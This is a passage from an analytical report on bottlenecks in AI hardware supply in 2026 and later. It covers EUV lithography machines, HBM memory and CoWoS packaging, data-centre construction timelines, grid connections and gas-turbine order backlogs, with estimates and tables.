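The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate roughly how much one year of ASML's production could add to chip output. In the third quarter, 54% of ASML's equipment revenue came from makers of logic chips and the rest from memory makers. If EUV machines are split the same way, about 35 of the 65 go to logic makers, enough for 126,000 more wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 cm², of which perhaps 40 are good enough to sell. If half of the extra wafers are used for AI processors, the machines ASML ships in 2026 would support about 30 million more AI dies a year, enough for 15 million of the two-die processors that Nvidia now sells.

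Several of these inputs are guesses, and the errors multiply:

| Input | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per machine per hour, on average | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| EUV layers per wafer | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Share of new logic wafers used for AI | one third | one half | three quarters |
| Usable dies per wafer | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| **Extra AI dies per year** | **9 million** | **30 million** | **95 million** |

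The low and high estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though none of the values used to calculate them is extreme. Both also assume that the fab has enough of every other machine and that memory and packaging are available.

### Will EUV limit AI computing late in the decade?

"ASML itself is now the bottleneck," says Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of Aureus, a wealth manager that owns ASML shares. There is a good case for this, since AI compute production is more than tripling each year, by CNAS's estimate, while ASML plans to ship about 30% more machines a year. There is no second supplier, and ASML's new campus will add little output before 2030. A dozen extra machines in 2028 would raise that year's output by only 11%.

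But growth in shipments doesn't show how fast compute can grow, because machines last for many years and each year's shipments add to the stock already in fabs. Newer machines are also faster. Dassen expects 30% more machines in 2027 to provide about 45% more wafer capacity, before counting upgrades to old ones. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, and ASML has demonstrated a light source that should allow about 330 by 2031. AI companies can also outbid other buyers for wafers, up to a point, and each generation of chips provides more computing power per wafer.

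The last of these most affects when EUV would become the limit. Epoch estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. As a crude illustration, if chipmakers made 1.5 million AI dies that year, compute production tripled annually and all the growth came from more dies, they would need to make 27 million more dies in 2027 than in 2026. That is slightly less than the machines shipped in 2026 could support in the central case. In 2028 they would need another 81 million, but the machines shipped in 2027 could support only about 44 million, so EUV would become the limit.

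If better designs raise the computing power of each die by half every year, the number of dies only has to double annually. That would take 12 million extra dies in 2028 and 48 million in 2030, and the machines would suffice until about 2031. Starting from 3 million dies, to allow for AI chips that aren't H100s, would make both dates about a year earlier.

TSMC said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, although its chief executive had described machines as scarce a month earlier. An industry official quoted by The Korea Times also thinks it is too early to speak of a bottleneck, but says one could emerge if demand stays this strong. TSMC's statement is compatible with ASML's warning of a shortfall, because TSMC is ASML's biggest customer and may well get the machines it wants while smaller buyers, or newcomers such as Terafab, have to wait.

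The warning also depends on chipmakers' forecasts, which could be too high. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, thinks a shortage of power for data centres, or of finance for AI projects, could reduce orders for ASML's machines. ASML could then have spare capacity, even though it is sold out today.

The supply of EUV machines is unlikely to be the main limit on AI compute before 2028. It could become the main limit after that, especially if improvements in chip design slow down or the share of EUV machines used for AI chips stops rising. ASML and Zeiss could still prevent much of a shortage around 2030, but they would probably have to commit to more factory space by about 2027. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027.

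## Memory and advanced packaging

A finished processor die can't run an AI model until someone has packaged it with memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every pair of processor dies, according to Tom's Hardware. Since 2023, AI companies have run short first of packaging and then of memory. TSMC eased the packaging shortage fairly quickly, at least for a while. The memory shortage began in 2025, and SK Hynix, one of only three big HBM makers, expects it to last through 2030.

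### Building an HBM stack

HBM starts as DRAM on an ordinary silicon wafer. The memory maker etches thousands of fine holes through each die and fills them with metal so signals can pass vertically. It then grinds the wafer thin, adds tiny solder bumps, cuts out the dies and bonds eight or twelve of them in a stack on a base die, which exchanges data with the processor. Podcast Pipeline (2025), a digest of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists two bonding methods. In one, the maker melts all the bumps in a stack at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound. In the other, it presses the layers together under heat with a film between them.

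A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to CNAS. The vertical connections take up space that could have held memory cells, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. A simplified formula combines the two effects:

*wafers per gigabyte (standard DRAM = 1) = relative area per gigabyte ÷ yield of finished stacks*

Suppose HBM needs twice as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and each layer has a 96% chance of surviving thinning and bonding. Then 0.96¹², or 61%, of twelve-layer stacks work, so the maker needs 2 ÷ 0.61, or 3.3, times as many wafers for the same capacity. With eight layers, 72% of stacks work and the maker needs 2.8 times as many.

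A memory maker that shifts production to HBM therefore makes less memory in total. If HBM's share of its wafers rises from 20% to 40%, and HBM uses 3.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte, total output falls by 17%. The maker would need 20% more wafers to restore its original output. SK Hynix told investors in October that, partly for this reason, more fabs don't necessarily mean more supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company also said that shrinking memory cells no longer raises output as much as it used to.

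Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to stretch the supply of memory dies. An AI chip with eight stacks then uses 64 dies instead of 96, so the same dies are enough for 50% more chips. Each chip gets a third less memory, although SK Hynix expects newer dies that hold more data to make up much of the difference.

### Joining memory to processors

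CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring, and places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on it. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. Conventional packages can't fit enough connections between processor and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

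A packaging line is faster to add than a fab because the wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors in a processor and doesn't require EUV machines. In an existing building, the main wait is for other tools, which take up to eight months to arrive. Engineers also get results sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing, whereas a leading-edge wafer spends three to four months in the fab. Including installation and testing, a new line in an existing building might plausibly take about a year.

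TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are industry estimates. Epoch collected the ones for years up to 2026 from trade publications, and Tom's Hardware reports the 2027 target, citing TrendForce.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth, using midpoints | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Estimate of actual capacity |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Estimate of actual capacity |
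| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Estimate of actual capacity |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times | Industry forecast |
| 2027 | 227,000 | 2.3 times | Reported target, date within the year unclear |

TrendForce's own figure for 2026 is just over 106,000 wafers a month. To reach 227,000, TSMC would have to add about 121,000 in one year, more than three times its largest previous addition. That looks very ambitious, and TSMC hasn't confirmed it.

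The number of chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers because packages are getting bigger. An HBM stack takes up about 1.2 cm² of the interposer. A package with one 8 cm² processor die and six stacks therefore needs an interposer of at least 15 cm², and one with two such dies and eight stacks needs about 26 cm². TSMC has to process 1.7 times as many CoWoS wafers to make as many of the larger packages, though each contains much more computing power.

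The EUV machines that ASML ships in 2026 could support perhaps 15 million more two-die AI processors a year. At 26 cm² each, these processors would need at least 46,000 additional CoWoS wafers a month. That is more than TSMC is adding in 2026, but the reported target for 2027 would easily cover it.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has also agreed to make interposers for TSMC under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but doesn't expect to ramp up production until the first half of 2028.

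Testing can hold up finished packages too. Compared with the generation before them, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test, and its next chips, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long as that earlier generation. In that case, a factory that switched from Blackwell to Rubin would need about twice as many testing machines to ship the same number of chips. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported in October that Nvidia had secured capacity for substrates, which may mean they are getting scarce as well.

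### How much of the supply goes into AI chips

Epoch has estimated how much of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest US designers of AI chips, used in 2024 and 2025. It starts with estimates of the number of chips they sold and adjusts for inventories and for chips that export controls left unsold. It then works out how many wafers and how much memory those chips needed, and when.

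To get each designer's share, Epoch divides this by an estimate of world supply. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at about $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis's independent estimate for that quarter is 385,000. For packaging, Epoch interpolates between year-end capacities like those above, and for HBM it uses the market's value in dollars.

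| Component | Four designers' share of 2025 supply | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 10–12% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | about 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Other parts | – | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| **Total** | | **$22.0 billion** | **$52.1 billion** |

The range for logic wafers comes from three versions of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS differ more. The introduction to the explorer gives a share of 80–85%, but only for the period after the shortage eased in the second quarter of 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives more than 90% for all of 2025. It compares the year's chips with the capacity available about eight weeks before they shipped, when TSMC had fewer packaging lines. The 87% in the table is for the calendar year.

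These shares limit how much more the four designers could get by outbidding other customers. A buyer with 11% of the supply could in principle get nine times as much, while one with 84% could get at most 19% more. Epoch estimates the designers' share of HBM in the fourth quarter at 97%, so they could get only 3% more. The 3% figure is slightly misleading, because memory makers can turn wafers meant for ordinary DRAM into HBM.

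HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the $30 billion increase in component spending. The components are still cheap compared with the data centres that depend on them, so it makes sense that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for its EUV machines.

Epoch's 97% figure is one of its less certain ones because it depends on the inventory Nvidia reported in late January 2026, and some of that memory may have been bought after the end of the quarter. The annual figures are more reliable. For example, TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch puts it at 69%.

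### Which component ran short, and for how long

Packaging was the first component to limit AI chip production, in 2023, according to CNAS. TSMC then more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024. Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 82% of that year's capacity, calculated from Epoch's wafer estimates, so some of it was probably unused at first. But by the fourth quarter, four chip designers were using 98% of the capacity, and 99% in the first quarter of 2025.

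Their share fell to 83% in the following quarter as TSMC opened more lines. On these figures, the second packaging shortage lasted about half a year. But the version of CoWoS that Blackwell uses remained in short supply while stocks of packages made with the older version built up. A lack of HBM may also have reduced the work available to some packaging lines, in which case new capacity explains only part of the easing.

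Packaging capacity may be getting tight again. Industry analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because there isn't enough CoWoS capacity. TSMC is said to be considering raising prices by up to 20%.

HBM became the main constraint during 2025. The four designers' share of the supply rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% by the end of that year. One reason was that new chips carry far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200 and 3.6 times as much as the H100. The other was that American export controls cut off most Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM before the rules took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China in December 2024.

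The rise in the American share therefore overstates how much scarcer HBM became, because part of the rise came from American buyers replacing Chinese ones. But there was still a shortage. The HBM market almost doubled in value, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and manufacturers still sold everything they could produce. In October 2026, well over a year after the shortage began, customers wanted more than twice as much as SK Hynix could supply.

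Logic wafers became harder to get in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest chips added to demand for TSMC's 3 nm process. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply wouldn't catch up with demand until 2027.

### New memory fabs

According to CNAS, memory makers cut their investment in fabs in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Investment in fabs takes about three years to increase output, so those cuts would limit supply in 2026 and 2027, whatever the makers spend now.

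SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, shows roughly how fast a memory maker can expand when it hurries. In October 2025 the company said it had opened the fab early, after two years of construction, and was moving in the first machines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. TrendForce reported that the building wasn't due to be finished until the end of that year, so SK Hynix began installing equipment while construction was still under way.

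SK Hynix (2026) now plans to bring M15X to maximum capacity by the end of 2026, a little over three years after construction began. That would be near the fast end of the three to five years that TSMC gives for a new logic fab, but M15X is an extension of an existing fab. It cost more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion).

The next big addition to memory capacity will be the first phase of SK Hynix's new site at Yongin. In October 2025 the company was trying to bring the schedule forward, and it now expects full-scale operation in 2027. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027.

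Other projects will take longer. SK Hynix broke ground on a packaging plant for AI memory in West Lafayette, Indiana, in August 2026, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). Earlier that year, the company announced a $13 billion production complex that isn't due to open until 2030, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports in *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*.

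Money isn't limiting SK Hynix's expansion. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from gains on an investment in another memory company. SK Hynix expects to invest considerably more in 2027, but it will adjust the amount to demand, since past gluts have given memory makers good reason to be careful.

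### When the memory shortage might end

SK Hynix has extended its shortage forecast by three years. In October 2025, it expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027. By July 2026, it expected the memory shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*. It repeated the 2030 date that October. Samsung expects the shortage to last until at least 2028, and Micron has said only that supply will fall well short of demand "for the foreseeable future".

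SK Hynix's order book has also lengthened. In October 2025 the company described its output as "virtually sold out" through 2026 (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). A year later it said that DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*). That claim includes orders still under negotiation, and signed long-term agreements cover a little more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

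Those agreements are still decent evidence of demand. They typically run for five years and include deposits, which make it costlier for customers to order more than they need. SK Hynix also says that before deciding how much capacity to build, it checks whether customers can pay and can get the other supplies they need.

TrendForce expects the memory shortage to end much earlier, with prices stabilising in the second half of 2027 and falling in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Its main reason is that high prices have reduced demand for consumer electronics, and it also expects new fabs to come online by 2028. In its pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Some investors worry about a glut by 2028, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers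 expand* (Wang, 2026).

Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, since such predictions support their prices and encourage customers to sign contracts. Jason Chen, the chairman of the computer maker Acer, has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues that any future glut would be milder than past ones because makers now tailor more of their AI memory to particular customers. That is plausible, but a customer that needs fewer AI chips will also need less of the memory tailored to it, and makers may struggle to sell the surplus to anyone else.

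The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. TrendForce's forecast covers memory prices in general, and phone and laptop memory could get cheaper while HBM stays scarce. SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that makers can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027, while cloud companies' capex grows by more than 60%. If that gap persists, AI companies will probably still be short of HBM in 2028. Weak phone and laptop sales would free wafers for HBM, but makers would have to give up three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM.

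## Building an AI data centre and putting its chips to work

Packaged AI chips can't be used until they're installed in a data centre with power and cooling. Building one takes one to three years, according to IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026), which reports findings from the research firm GlobalData. That's quicker than building a fab, but developers often need about as long again before construction starts. Projects that broke ground in the year to the third quarter of 2026 had been announced a little over two years earlier, on average, compared with about 18 months between 2020 and mid-2025.

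Some of the increase may only mean that developers now announce projects earlier. But the average excludes projects that haven't broken ground, and most announced projects are still in planning.

### From a plot of land to a first workload

A developer first has to secure land, permits and a source of power. In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) treat a project as high-risk until it has at least two of the three. They say that delivering a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

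The permits usually cover the building, its water use and its air pollution, since most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts. Larger projects tend to be further behind in permitting. In early 2026, 53% of planned US projects had passed that stage, but they made up only 32% of planned capacity, according to the American Public Power Association.

Permit problems can also delay a well-funded project. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that a gas-powered campus in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. By then the state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to get its first power in 2029. Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice to limit its financial liability, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

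Once they have permits, builders clear the site, lay foundations and put up the shell. Contractors then install the electrical and cooling equipment, and engineers test it. Technicians bring in the server racks, connect them to the cooling and the network, and check for faults. Checking the network is especially important for AI because training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, and a single bad link can hold up all of them. After that, the cluster can run its first workload.

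The shell of a data centre often goes up faster than the rest. In March 2025 the developer DataOne set out to build the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast parts and a lot of prefabricated equipment. The shell went up very fast, but late deliveries added two months, and the electrical and cooling work took far longer than the shell. By October the building had enough cooling for 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the other 25 MW in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after it announced the target, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

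Many of the steps can overlap. Hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear while they are planning a project, and a factory can assemble cooling modules while builders pour the foundations. Technicians can fill one hall with servers while electricians work in the next. The sequence within a single hall is much more rigid, because servers need power and cooling, and technicians can't test the whole network until the servers are installed.

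Developers can bring part of a large campus into use early by building it in phases. The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is developing for Oracle and OpenAI, consists of buildings that draw about 147 MW each. Two of them were probably in full operation by late September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which projected that the campus would pass 1 GW in July 2026. Reaching 1 GW takes seven buildings, so Crusoe would have to add one every two months. If it instead opened all seven together in July 2026, it would lose about 40 building-months of use, equal to nearly six months of use of all seven buildings.

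### How Epoch AI measures construction times

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three milestones at each large site. The first is the start of visible land clearing or construction. The second is the start of operation, marked by signs that the site is drawing power or that a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. The third is when total power capacity, including cooling, reaches 1 GW.

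Satellite images don't show when servers start running, so Epoch assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete. It considers this a typical time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch postpones the assumed start date until it finds evidence of both.

In November 2025 Epoch estimated that AI data centres would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. These were largely projections, because no site on its list had reached 1 GW yet. Epoch expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic to be the first, in January 2026, followed by xAI's Colossus 2, its second data centre in Memphis, in February, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March and Meta's Prometheus in May. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2.

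At least one of Epoch's forecasts from that month was close. Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and Microsoft said in April that Fairwater had come online. Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data centre by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but this doesn't show whether xAI reached 1 GW within a year. According to the same page, the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation. This presumably refers to their first buildings, so it isn't comparable with the time to 1 GW.

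Epoch AI has expanded its dataset from 13 US sites to 86 sites worldwide. Its *Methodology* estimates that the dataset covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, though the share could be between 30% and 79%.

Epoch's dates are approximate. It assumes that fitting out a hall takes 150 days, so if a builder does it in 100, the date will be 50 days late. Clouds can hide the start of construction, and companies disagree on whether "operational" means that a site has power or that its chips are running. Permits and detailed images arrive at irregular intervals, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch first finds evidence that it has passed 1 GW.

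Power estimates add a larger error. Epoch often has to infer a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and it thinks about 80% of its estimates for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a campus that adds 147 MW every two months, overestimating capacity by 300 MW would date the 1 GW milestone about four months too early. Abilene's power is relatively easy to estimate because Epoch has six sources for it, which give 139 to 190 MW per building.

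Epoch also includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. This leaves out many projects that stall, so a typical announced project will probably take longer than those in the dataset.

### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. It launched the site in August 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 server draws up to about 1.3 kW per chip, so with Epoch's usual allowances for other equipment and cooling the site would have needed roughly 200 MW.

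| Site | Start | First operation | Size at first operation | Later size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | About May 2024 | August 2024, achieved | About 200 MW | About 300,000 H100-equivalents, achieved |
| Stargate, Abilene | June 2024 | By September 2025, probably achieved | About 290 MW | 1.2 GW, planned |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Announced December 2024 | January 2028, projected | Not known | About 5 million H100-equivalents, planned |

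(An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one H100. Newer chips provide more of it per watt, so Hyperion won't need 50 times as much power as the original Colossus. Epoch made its projection for Hyperion in November 2025.)

xAI built Colossus quickly mainly because it moved into an existing factory. It skipped land clearing, foundations and the shell, and started almost at once on power, cooling and racks. It also used mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and had chips to install as soon as the halls were ready. The 122 days therefore cover only part of a normal project, and they exclude any time xAI spent finding the building and ordering chips, which also counts towards the lead time.

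Other companies can copy this if they find a large empty factory near a good power supply, but there can't be many that suit a campus of a gigawatt or more. DataOne's project in New Jersey, which used a new building, aimed for the same four months with a quarter of the power but took more than twice as long.

The gap between the sites narrows once the first building is open. Colossus added about 50 MW a month over its four months of construction. Abilene would average about 40 MW a month from June 2024 to July 2026, when it is projected to reach 1 GW, but over 70 MW a month from September 2025. The main benefit of an existing building is avoiding the wait at the start. For a very large campus, the number of buildings that crews can fit out at once probably matters more.

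A campus that starts quickly can still fall short of its planned size. OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2 GW but dropped the idea because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's frequent changes to its demand forecasts, according to Powerstack, a newsletter from the data firm Sightline Climate. Winter weather also damaged the site's liquid cooling in January 2026 and shut the site down for a few days.

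### How much of the capacity promised for 2026 is real

In spring 2026, many news stories claimed that half of the US data-centre capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from a February report by Sightline, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), which covered the whole world, not just the US. Wang counted at least 16 GW due in 2026 at about 140 large sites. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

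Wang concluded that 30–50% of the 16 GW might be late, which is a forecast of delays and doesn't mean that developers had cancelled anything. She based it partly on the record for 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. (Latitude Media (2026) describes the 26% as a share of 110 projects instead of a share of capacity.)

On 1 April Bloomberg published figures from Sightline showing that about 5 GW of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity due in 2026 was under construction. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets had within days turned this into a claim that half of all data centres were being cancelled. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeated the February figures and attributed them to Currence, but this wasn't independent confirmation because Currence is Sightline's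 new name. The firm has also said that roughly half of all announced US capacity, not just capacity due in 2026, will never be built, according to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*.

Later counts of capacity under construction are much higher. The property firm JLL found more than 66 GW being built in North America in mid-2026, according to Network World's *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*. In November, ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) gave a figure of 70 GW for the United States alone.

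| Source | Area | Projects covered | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | World | Large sites due in 2026 | 5 of 16 GW |
| Sightline, published by Bloomberg in April | United States | Due in 2026 | 5 of 12 GW |
| JLL, mid-2026 | North America | Not limited to 2026 | 66 GW |
| ABI Research, November 2026 | United States | Not limited to 2026 | 70 GW |

Most of the difference probably comes from the years covered, since many of the sites in the larger counts will open in 2027 or later. But Sightline also seems to have missed a lot of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW of their own sites under construction. They also say that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite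 images show no work on the site.

SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, so it has a reason to criticise Sightline's. It says SemiAnalysis' own forecast for hyperscalers' own North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months, but this is fairly weak evidence because a stable forecast can still be wrong. Microsoft's figures support the criticism better. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Microsoft alone said it added about 1 GW in the first quarter of 2026.

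US deliveries in 2026 can't be fully counted until the year is over, but even Sightline's forecast implies a record. If 30–50% of the 16 GW slipped, 8–11 GW would still arrive on time, between a third more than in 2025 and nearly twice as much.

The best guide to the next two years is Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Its figures imply that US developers have planned 109 GW for 2027–28 and will eventually complete about 72 GW of it. About half of the planned capacity is already under construction or has a roof. Rystad expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the 72 GW past its planned year, which would leave roughly 50 GW on time, a little under half of what was planned. Goldman Sachs also expects only about half of planned capacity to be built in the near term. Inexperience may be one reason, because first-time developers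 account for almost half of the US pipeline, according to a Bloomberg column quoted by The Week.

### From delivered chips to working chips

Chips can also stand idle after delivery. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that hardware took about three months to install before it earned money. By late 2025 the wait had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Both descriptions are the company's own, and the second is vague, but the drop is consistent with Microsoft's shorter dock-to-live times.

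Quick installation only helps if the building is ready. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 CoreWeave cut its capex forecast for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion and said a developer was behind schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues link the delay to Core Scientific, which had promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. Several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, still had no chillers in late October.

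The delay between a chip's sale and its use has a large effect on estimates of working compute, because the stock of chips is growing fast. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were working if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two quarters. The delay can be longer than CoreWeave's installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives anything.

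If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and the delay is *L* years, then

*share of sold chips in use = g⁻ᴸ*

If the stock of chips triples each year, a three-month delay leaves 76% of chips in use and a one-month delay leaves 91%. Cutting the delay from three months to one would therefore add about 20% to working compute. This gain would happen only once, because the stock would then grow at the same rate as before.

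Idle chips are also expensive. Epoch's cost model puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and the building, land and utility works at $12 billion. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for three months costs about $1.3 billion per gigawatt. Leaving the building empty for three months costs about $0.2 billion if it loses its value over 15 years. A company that can't time both exactly should therefore try to finish the building first.

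## Getting electricity to the site

A finished data centre can stand idle for years if it has no electricity. The developer may have to wait for permission to connect to the grid, for new lines and substations to carry the power, and for new power plants to generate it. A developer who finds land beside a large substation, in a region with spare generation, may need only permission to connect. The waits can overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay.

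### Permission, lines and power plants

A developer applies to the local utility or grid operator for permission to connect. Engineers there simulate the network with the new data centre switched on, look for equipment that would overload, and decide what to upgrade. The developer then agrees to cover some of the cost. These studies are hard to speed up because each result depends on the projects ahead in the queue. If one of those drops out, the engineers may have to redo their work.

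The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, used to study projects one at a time. It is now grouping them into batches because more than 1,800 requests overwhelmed the old system, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that a large new site might wait up to seven years for a connection. Many sites elsewhere connect sooner.

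A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). A data centre can easily be finished before the line that will supply it. Bloomberg reported that two completed data centres in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 MW, stood empty in November 2025 while the city's utility worked on a grid upgrade due to finish in 2028.

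Power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical US plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to commercial operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Most of these plants were wind, solar and battery projects, so the figure is only a rough guide for gas plants.

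Power generation is much less of a constraint in China. The newsletter ruima calculates that China has added at least twenty times as much power as its AI sector is expected to need over the next five years. In the United States, AI's expected need equals 50–70% of the power added. Chinese developers should therefore rarely have to wait for a new power plant. But this comparison doesn't show how long they wait for a grid connection, and a national surplus is of little use to a site with a weak local grid.

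### The queue for turbines and transformers

Most of the large American power plants that could be built for AI before 2030 would burn gas, and few companies make the biggest gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, was taking reservations in July 2026 for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of turbines under contract and production of 20 GW a year. At that rate, filling the orders would take 5.8 years, but the company plans to raise output to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, which would shorten the wait. The table's figures for 2027 and 2029 are interpolated.

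| Period | Output | Total shipped since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 32 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW (target) | 56 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 83 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW (target) | 113 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 143 GW |

On this schedule, GE Vernova would ship the last of the 116 GW in early 2031, about 4.6 years after the July call. By the end of September, the company had 122 GW under contract, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026), and shipping all of it would take until the middle of 2031. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

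This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, only 53 GW of the 116 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were slot reservations, which customers pay for but haven't yet turned into orders. If none became orders, the queue would clear in late 2028. That's unlikely, since GE Vernova expects to convert many of them by the end of 2026, but some slots will probably come free. Second, the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year. If output stayed at that rate, the queue would be nearly ten years long. But shipments vary from quarter to quarter, and in January GE Vernova (2026) expected a total in the "high teens" for the year.

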